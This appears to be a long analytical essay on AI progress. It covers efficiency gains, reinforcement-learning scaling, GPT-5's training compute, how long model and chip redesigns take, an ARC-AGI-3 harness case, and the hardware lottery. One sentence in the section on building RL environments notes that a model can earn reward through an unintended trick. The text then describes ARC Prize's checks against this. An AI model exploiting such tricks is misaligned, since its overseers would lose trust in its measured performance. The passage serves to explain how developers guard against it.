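The 3× figure is similar to the best-known estimate for training, but it measures the cost of running a model. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation explains most of the 3×. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, until a small model reaches a score that once required a large one. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation and better data as algorithmic progress, so their result is compatible with his explanation. Nobody has measured how much of the 3× comes from distillation.

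Developers can also lower the running cost by training a small model on far more text than would be efficient if only the training cost mattered. Patel and Han report that leading models use up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla allocation. The price of a fixed score can thus fall when developers spend more on training. Forecasters can use the 3× rate to predict the cost of running AI systems, but it does not confirm a 3× rate for training.

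### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem and compared each result with the average for that problem. If four attempts succeed, each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

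The method therefore needs many suitably difficult problems with reliable checkers, which makes it partly a data improvement. It also encourages the model to write out long reasoning when that leads to correct answers, so the finished model uses more compute at inference.

Developers had already achieved some of these effects by other means. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such methods in 2023 and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks tested. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but the methods often made inference much more expensive.

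| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | above 9× on many benchmarks | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | above 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 200× |
| An agent that searches over and revises its attempts | above 10× on a coding benchmark | about 80× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10× on several benchmarks | unchanged |

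In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the gain from early reasoning models. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which they assumed was GPT-4o with reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

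Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, which allows a rough division of the gain between reasoning training and longer reasoning at inference. The two contributed about equally, or roughly 3× each if the total was 10×. Extended reasoning multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20, and even without it the model produced two to three times as much output as its predecessor. Much of the gain therefore came from extra inference compute. The division assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

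Reasoning helped on most benchmarks, but about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken improved little. The 10× was also a one-time gain from introducing a new method, so forecasters should not assume it will recur every year.

Higher inference spending can make software progress look faster than it is. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, the yearly improvement in their data fell by about half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on the other two benchmarks. The cost of running the record-setting model rose between 3× and 18× a year. A capability forecast should therefore specify how much inference a user can afford.

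### Slopes and ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed on unseen problems, R₀ is its starting value and C is the compute used. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

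Some changes to the training recipe mainly affected the slope, B. In one comparison, replacing the loss function raised B from 1.77 to 2.01. If C_mid is the same, the steeper curve reaches 90% of the possible gain with 14% less compute and 99% with 27% less. The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as the model approaches its ceiling.

Other changes raised the ceiling itself. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of compute would take the old recipe to 0.55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, so a short test could favour the worse recipe.

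These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final recipe, the ceiling barely changed, even without the precision fix. The curves predicted larger runs well. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely matched its results at 100,000 GPU-hours. That evidence comes mainly from mathematics, with test problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems.

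More recent results show that the gains can be narrow. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues also found that the reliability of fitted curves varied with the training data and the subject tested.

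They also examined whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more dependable. After training, the models often solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training had concentrated on methods the model already used. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Extra pre-training compute usually improves a model across many subjects, so a gain measured on mathematics alone is a poor substitute for it.

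### GPT-5 and the size of the final run

OpenAI's recent models show how much these methods can do without a larger training run. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if it had followed that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

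Epoch AI's explanation is that expanding post-training was cheap because it had been so small. In its example, a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Reasoning methods then let it reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

The saving arose because other ways of improving a model had become cheaper, not because pre-training had stopped working. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 performed as well as predicted or better.

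GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that capability can rise without a larger final training run, but not that it can rise without more total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, mostly for work other than GPT-5's final run. If a larger model produced some of GPT-5's training data, part of that model's compute should also count toward GPT-5's total.

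The opportunity is also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can expand reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. In its illustration, post-training would cost as much as pre-training after four months and $200 million after eight, bringing the total above the original $202 million. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Attributing a 600-fold fall in cost

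Comparing two small models shows how difficult it is to separate these sources. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Nanochat, a project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months.

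Byrnes suggests that the total might be "something like" 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from better data, which multiply to 600×. The hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar over seven years, but the other three are guesses. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the data factor reflects the change to a carefully filtered collection of educational pages.

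Even the hardware factor is doubtful. The price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to about $3, or 2.6×. If hardware contributed only 6× in total, an H100 would be 2.3 times as fast as a TPU v3. But the H100's listed 16-bit peak is about eight times the TPU v3's, which would make the hardware factor 21×. Everything else would then contribute about 28×, compared with 100× in Byrnes's split.

Patel and Han used a similar amount of compute in their experiment and found a joint gain of 15× from models and data. That leaves 1.9× for optimisation. The critical comment on Byrnes's post lists utilisation figures for large training runs that varied by less than a factor of two between 2019 and 2025, so 1.9× is near the upper end of what better utilisation could provide. The table shows two versions of this alternative, which differ only in whether data or model design is credited first.

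| Source of the saving | Byrnes | Alternative, data first | Alternative, model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6× | 21× | 21× |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.25× | 3.7× |
| Optimisation | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.9× |
| Data | 8× | 12× | 4× |
| Product | 600× | about 600× | about 590× |

All three columns fit the fall in cost, but data's share on a logarithmic scale ranges from 22% to 39% and hardware's from 28% to 48%. The alternatives also have weaknesses, because Patel and Han used different benchmarks and a different 2025 dataset.

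Retraining GPT-2 once with its original design and data, but on H100s with current software, could rule out some of these splits, because the cost would show the combined effect of hardware and optimisation. Byrnes's figures multiply to 15×, which implies a cost of about $2,900, while the alternatives multiply to 40×, which implies about $1,100. Repeating the run with nanochat's data would then show how much the data contributed.

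## How long it takes to redesign a model for a new task

Developers can apply some of these improvements within days but must wait for the next large training run to apply others. When a model does badly at a new kind of work, its developer can change the software around it, adjust its parameters or train a new model. The table gives rough times, most of them inferred from dated events or amounts of compute, because companies rarely publish how long their projects take.

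| Change | Rough time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools or context management | Hours to weeks | A fix that OpenAI published 20 days after a poor test result |
| Fine-tuning, including adapters | About a day of computing, plus preparing examples | Under 1% of the compute of a three-month run |
| Reinforcement learning in new environments | Days to weeks of computing, often months of building | A run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and eight months between the preview and launch of one set of 135 environments |
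| New pre-training run | Three months or more, plus preparation | Reported length of frontier runs |
| New architecture | One to several years | Three years from the first transformer to GPT-3 |

### Changing the software around the model

A prompt is only text, so a developer can rewrite it in minutes. Adding a tool means writing a program that carries out the model's requests, such as database searches, and returns the results as text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness has to drop or summarise older material. Choosing what the model can still read is called context management.

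This kind of redesign doesn't change the model's parameters. The slow part is finding out what went wrong and testing a fix on enough tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, dates GPT-5.6's score to 9 July 2026 in its *Results* list. OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) on 29 July. If OpenAI started work only after the score appeared, the project took at most 20 days, including the tests and the write-up.

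### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the new task. The developer can adjust every parameter, or keep the original parameters fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. In the most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation, a table W of d × d parameters becomes W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Training an adapter needs much less memory than adjusting every parameter, and one copy of the model can serve many tasks with different adapters.

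Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes up to 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained in 90 days, 1% is less than a day on the same chips, or nine days on a tenth of them. Collecting and checking the training examples can easily take longer, and the developer also has to test whether the model has lost other skills.

Some systems do this training during the test itself. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, describes test-time training, in which a system does all its task-specific learning on the puzzle it is solving. This is possible because each puzzle in the first two ARC benchmarks comes with a few worked examples.

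### Building environments for reinforcement learning

To use reinforcement learning on a task with many steps, a developer needs an environment, which is a program that presents a situation, accepts the model's actions and checks whether they succeeded. If the model can earn the reward through luck or an unintended trick, training will reinforce the behavior that earned it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes how ARC Prize checked its environments. ARC Prize ran random players for up to a million steps to confirm that luck could not beat any level after the first. It also mapped the states a player could reach and aimed to accept a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. It replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same moves always gave the same result, and had ten members of the public try each environment.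 About eight months passed between the preview in July 2025 and the launch of 135 environments in March 2026. A company that only wants training problems could skip the human testing and work faster. It could also spend far more, since Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic, which include such environments, in the billions of dollars.

The training itself can be short. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues, 100,000 GPU-hours, would take about four days on 1,000 GPUs. But more chips do not help if the model has to finish each round of attempts before it can learn from them. If each attempt takes an hour and training needs 200 rounds, the run lasts more than eight days however many chips it uses, unless the developer lets the rounds overlap.

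### A new pre-training run

Before a large training run, developers collect and filter the data, choose the model's size and test the training setup on smaller models. The run then takes three months or more for frontier models, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Adding chips shortens the run only up to a point, because each update to the parameters depends on the previous one, and splitting the work among more chips requires more communication between them. Post-training and safety tests follow.

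Companies have an economic reason to stop lengthening frontier training runs by 1.4× a year. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and the computing power it can afford grows at a continuous rate g. If it starts training L years before that date, it is limited to the chips and budget available at the start, so its total compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g.

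Epoch AI calculates that with better hardware alone, g is 0.28 and the best length for a training run is about 3.5 years. Including growing budgets raises g to 1.31 and cuts the best length to about nine months. On the current trend, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could slow once runs stop getting longer, unless companies buy chips faster.

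Software progress of 3× a year adds 1.1 to g, which shortens the best run length to five months. This assumes that a company cannot change its methods or add chips after starting a run. That assumption is too strict, so the best length is probably somewhat longer.

Chan and colleagues mention that a developer can avoid long training runs by continuing to improve one pre-trained model through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of performance sooner. If software efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 90 days now would take 30 days on the same chips a year later. Developers who want the best possible model will usually use the saved time for a larger run.

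### A new architecture, and ideas that fail at scale

A new architecture needs everything a pre-training run needs, plus new kernels, new settings and tests at several sizes. The transformer was introduced in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3, the first very large language model built on it, in 2020.

The tests take time because a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. Suppose a new form of attention cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that factor shrinks by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. It is about 1.05 at 10²² FLOP and 0.69 at 10²⁶, where the new design needs about 45% more compute than the old one. A researcher who tests only at 10²⁰ FLOP would adopt a change that harms the final model. Pilots at 1% and 10% of the compute of a 90-day run would expose the problem, but they would occupy the entire cluster for ten days to test a single idea.

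It isn't clear how often such large tests are needed. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but also that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

Small refinements to small models come much faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text in the least time on eight H100s. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, keeps a dated log of the records, of which these are a few:

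| Date | Training time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, a GPT-2 training program by Karpathy |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Rotary encoding and a better learning rate |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster attention over much longer texts |
| 16 January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Different attention ranges in different layers, and smaller changes |

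Contestants sped up training of one small model 15-fold in under eight months. Part of the gain came from faster kernels and lower precision, which count as utilisation, and the contestants tuned everything to that one model. They could also test ideas faster than any frontier laboratory can, because one machine can complete 480 three-minute runs in a day, while a cluster can complete only about four 90-day runs in a year.

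Muon went from the speedrun record to release in a trillion-parameter model in nine months. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used it to train that model, Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025. With Muon, some of the numbers inside attention grew out of control at larger sizes, so Moonshot had to add a step that limits them.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns the log into a test for AI agents. An agent receives the code for one record and has to match the speed of the next, with or without hints such as a description of the change. Agents in mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints, but those models are now more than a year old, so the result is poor evidence about current ones. The benchmark also tests only whether agents can reproduce known ideas, which is easier than finding them.

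### The worked case: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games on a coloured grid. The games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each completed level is the ratio of the human baseline's number of actions to the player's, squared, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels have more weight.

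ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* when OpenAI launched the model in early September 2026. The report compares two harnesses on the semi-private set of games that ARC Prize uses for official scores. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

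| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Points added | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
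| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were measured at different effort levels. At equal effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction in July, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

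These results are strong evidence that software around a fixed model can greatly change what it achieves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games. A forecaster who had seen only the standard score would have underestimated what customers could do with Astra.

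The change was quick partly because OpenAI had already done the slow work of training its models to use retained reasoning and compaction. The adapter restored the conditions the models were trained for. A model without that training might gain much less from the same settings.

Most of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra remains when both use the standard harness. Sol scored 7.8% with it and Astra scored 62.7%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with the new harness, which credits the model with the harness's effect too. The 62.7% is also hard to interpret, because the squared score combines efficiency with level completion. Astra could get it by completing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline's efficiency but completing only levels worth 62.7% of the weight.

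A harness designed for particular games is less informative. One from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Extra machinery does not always help. One winner of a contest described by ARC Prize (2026) got its best score with all of it switched off. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a general harness with memory and code execution scored 5.2% on the public games, while one built with as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3%.

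Strands Agents, a harness vendor, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness. The official score is 30.16%. Outsiders normally have access only to the public games, which are easier than the ones used for the official score.

A score of 99.9% also does not establish general ability. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real work. Astra's run also cost about $340 a game, while human participants received less than $18. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor.

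### Why general models need less redesign

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs that tried to encode how grandmasters think. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings beat hand-written rules about language. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had put years of work into the knowledge that computation made unnecessary.

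DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Later that year its successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected board positions to get more training data. DeepMind had to remove this step because it relied on Go's symmetry and fails in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. The designers also had to allow for draws and write a new encoding of the board and moves for each game.

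After these changes, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, in four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips. The four hours don't include the years spent developing the method. Because the method is general, its developers didn't have to repeat that work for each game, though they still had to train AlphaZero separately for each one.

Language models often need no changes for a new task, because a user can describe the task in the prompt. Some can also write the software a task requires. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A human engineer might have needed days to write these programs, but Astra wrote them during the test.

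### Slow feedback and training for the test

AlphaZero had a perfect simulator that could play millions of games and determine each result with certainty, but many subjects have nothing similar. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. If each experiment takes two weeks and the next depends on its result, a laboratory gets 26 rounds a year. Noise also increases the number of trials needed. A researcher needs about 1,560 trials of each method to reliably distinguish a 55% success rate from 50%. A program that checks answers can easily run that many, but it may be impossible when each trial uses living cells or a patient.

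A model that is quickly redesigned for a new task may also have improved only on that kind of task. ARC Prize distinguishes between preparing a system with knowledge of the public games and preparing it for this kind of game in general, for instance by training on thousands of imitations. Keeping the official games private prevents only the first. The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.16% in July 2026, but Anthropic has not explained it. The benchmark had launched four months earlier, which was enough time to build imitation games and train on them. A general improvement would explain the jump equally well. Testing the model on unfamiliar tasks in a different format would help to distinguish between these explanations.

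### Release intervals and the lag of open models

Outsiders cannot see how long a redesign takes, so they often estimate it from the time between releases. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's results on 9 July, 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026, which are 55, 27 and 49 days apart. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the intervals are 84 and 69 days. All five intervals are shorter than a three-month training run.

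Companies can release models this often because they work on several at once or build several from the same pre-trained model. If a redesign takes a year and four teams start three months apart, the company has a new model every three months. With eight teams, it would have one every six weeks, but each redesign would still take a year. Companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons, and a new version number may refer to a smaller model or a modest update.

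A second outside measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. In theory, followers need fewer experiments than leaders, but the evidence is thin and inconclusive. Epoch AI compared how companies divide their research compute between experiments and final training runs, but had only three data points. The Chinese developer MiniMax fits the theory, while its rival Z.ai does not.

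The lag also depends on how many chips a follower has and whether it publishes its model. The lag can be shorter than the time a redesign takes. If a closed laboratory and an open one each spend a year on the same improvement, and the open one starts four months later, the measured lag is four months.

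## How long it takes to redesign a chip and the software that runs on it

Developers can change a harness in days and train a new model in months, but a new chip takes years because a factory has to make it. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, a high-performance chip on a leading manufacturing process usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory. Production and installation follow. A new chip often needs new kernels too, but these are software, so engineers can write them in days or months.

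### The stages of a chip project

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects choose number formats, memory and network links, and simulate the workloads | 3–9 months |
| Logic design | Engineers write code describing what the circuits do at each tick of the clock | 9–18 months |
| Verification | Engineers test that code for errors | Alongside logic design, until tape-out |
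| Physical layout | Engineers and software place the circuits and route the wires between them | 6–12 months, partly overlapping |
| Tape-out | The company makes its final checks and sends off the design | Days to weeks |
| Fabrication | The factory builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers | 3–5 months |
| Packaging | A packaging plant joins the chip to its memory | Weeks to 2 months |
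| Testing | Engineers run the first chips, look for faults and may order a corrected version | 3–12 months |
| Volume production | Factories raise their output | 6–12 months |
| Installation | Crews fit the chips into racks and connect them | Weeks to months if the building and power are ready |

Companies rarely publish the length of each stage, so these are rough figures for a large chip, and projects vary widely.

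During logic design, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code. They verify it heavily because they can't patch finished silicon as they would a program. Correcting a circuit requires making new masks (the stencils used to print it) and manufacturing the chip again.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. It started an urgent project to build a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a graphics processor. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. On average the chip ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors Google was using at the time.

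The TPU's designers saved time by keeping the design simple. They put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers, and had the server send it instructions so that it didn't have to fetch its own. They also left out circuits for skipping zeros and many energy-saving features. As a result, the TPU drew 88% of its full power when it was 10% busy.

The schedule also made the TPU slower than it could have been. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues studied. They calculated that with more time, they could have used the faster memory of Nvidia's K80, which would have made the TPU about 1.9 times as fast on average, including time spent on the host server. The software took longer to mature than the chip had taken to build. Google needed 18 months after deployment to develop a better way of allocating the TPU's on-chip memory.

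### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn chip designs into products. OpenAI (2026) claims that it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing. It believes this is a record for an advanced high-performance chip.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | SemiAnalysis |
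| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL, nine months before tape-out | Inferred |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | SemiAnalysis |
| About May 2026 | Testing of real chips begins | Inferred from SemiAnalysis |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Most of the scheduled production | SemiAnalysis |

The nine months cover only part of the project. They start at the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk. Jalapeño took about a year from architecture concept to tape-out. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. HotHardware's comparison of nine months with the usual two to three years therefore uses different starting points.

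The dates after tape-out are less certain. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had been testing real chips for three months, which suggests that fabrication and packaging took about six months. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's Codex model was running on the chip in early 2026, which would make that stage shorter.

Google's engineers got their TPU into service in 15 months without help from language models, while OpenAI's Jalapeño will have taken about two and a half years if OpenAI meets its target. But the TPU was a much simpler chip, made with an older manufacturing process and ordinary memory. Jalapeño uses a leading process, the newest high-bandwidth memory and a network joining up to 2,048 chips.

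AI also wasn't the only reason for Jalapeño's quick design. The three OpenAI engineers who gave the talk, Richard Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, had all co-written Google's TPU paper. Broadcom supplied physical design expertise. Ho explains in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that OpenAI chose an established AMD processor for the host servers to reduce risk and finish sooner. Nobody has published an estimate of how long the same team would have needed without AI.

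### How companies release a chip every year

Companies overlap their chip projects, as they do with models. To release a chip every year when each takes three years, a company needs three projects under way at any time. OpenAI appears to be adopting this pattern. In August 2026 it was testing its first chip, developing a second and planning a third. HotHardware reports that the second is due in 2028, with yearly releases after that.

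Shorter projects don't necessarily mean faster yearly progress. Suppose AI cuts each project from three years to two, but the company still starts one a year. Its chips arrive a year earlier than they would have, but after that one-time gain they improve at the same yearly rate as before. For a lasting increase in that rate, the company has to start projects more often or make larger improvements in each generation.

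Overlapping chip projects also delay the use of lessons from earlier chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the second chip as "deep in development" before the first had entered service. OpenAI must therefore have made many decisions about the second chip before it knew how the first performed for customers. A shorter project would let designers use more recent evidence, even if the time between releases stayed the same.

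### General processors, reprogrammable chips and fixed designs

A buyer who expects the workload to change can choose a general processor, which runs almost any program but uses extra energy and chip area to do so. Graphics processors are less general than ordinary server processors but much faster at multiplying tables of numbers.

Engineers can reconnect the circuits of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) after manufacture, so they can change its design without waiting for a factory. The switches and spare wiring that allow this also make the chip slower. Google began the TPU project with FPGAs but abandoned them because they could not compete with graphics processors. Microsoft deployed FPGAs for neural networks in the same year that Google deployed the TPU, and both chips were made with a 28-nanometre process. By Jouppi and colleagues' figures, the TPU could perform about 58 times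 as many multiply-and-adds a second as Microsoft's FPGA (65,536 units at 700 MHz against 3,926 at 200 MHz), although the FPGA's operations were more precise.

An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is designed for one kind of work but can still be programmable within that field. The TPU had about a dozen instructions, and the same chip ran three kinds of network. Jalapeño can run models from several developers, but Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design it for training. Wiring a chip for a single architecture trades even more flexibility for speed.

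The advantage of a fixed chip shrinks while designers are still working on it. Suppose its planned speed is ten times that of today's general chips for the same price, but it will take 2.5 years to arrive. General chips meanwhile improve 1.4× a year:

1. In 2.5 years, general chips become 1.4^2.5, or 2.3, times as fast.
2. The fixed chip's lead on arrival is 10 ÷ 2.3, or about 4.3×.
3. General chips catch up after ln 10 / ln 1.4, or 6.8 years from the start, which is 4.3 years after the fixed chip arrives.

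The savings from a specialized chip also have to cover the cost of designing it. A company that would otherwise spend $1 billion on general chips could get the same speed from specialized ones for about $230 million, saving $770 million. If the design cost $500 million, the project would break even by replacing about $650 million of general chips. If there is a 50% chance that the workload changes and makes the chip useless, that doubles to $1.3 billion, assuming the company finds out before it orders the chips.

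New methods can remove the fixed chip's lead even if the chip still works. If general chips can use improvements that save 1.8× a year and the fixed chip cannot, the savings compound over 2.5 years to about 4.3× (1.8^2.5), which cancels the lead by the time the fixed chip arrives. Better training data would not reduce the lead, since the fixed chip could still load parameters trained on it.

Chip designers can easily misjudge future workloads. In July 2016, LSTMs made up 29% of the work on Google's TPUs, and the transformer appeared the next year. Designers outside Google were already focusing on the wrong networks. Jouppi and colleagues found that all nine papers on neural-network chips at the leading computer architecture conference of 2016 dealt with convolutional networks, which made up about 5% of Google's workload.

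General chips can also improve much faster than 1.4× a year if their designers adopt the specialised chip's methods. The TPU's peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second was about 33 times the K80's peak per die. Nvidia's later P40, which also had fast 8-bit arithmetic, reached 47 trillion, about half the TPU's peak. The TPU still had about 6.5 times as many peak operations per watt of rated power as the P40.

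### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method decades before 2012, but ordinary processors ran it too slowly. Google's 2012 experiment in recognising cats used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip developed for video games.

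The hardware lottery reinforces itself because chip designers build faster circuits for the models people already use, which makes competing models relatively slower. According to *FlashAttention-4*, matrix multiplication became 2.25 times as fast from the H100 to the B200, while the number of circuits for calculating exponentials stayed the same. An algorithm limited by matrix multiplication therefore ran up to 2.25 times as fast on the new chip, while one limited by exponentials gained almost nothing. The second algorithm would have needed a comparable improvement of its own to keep its relative position.

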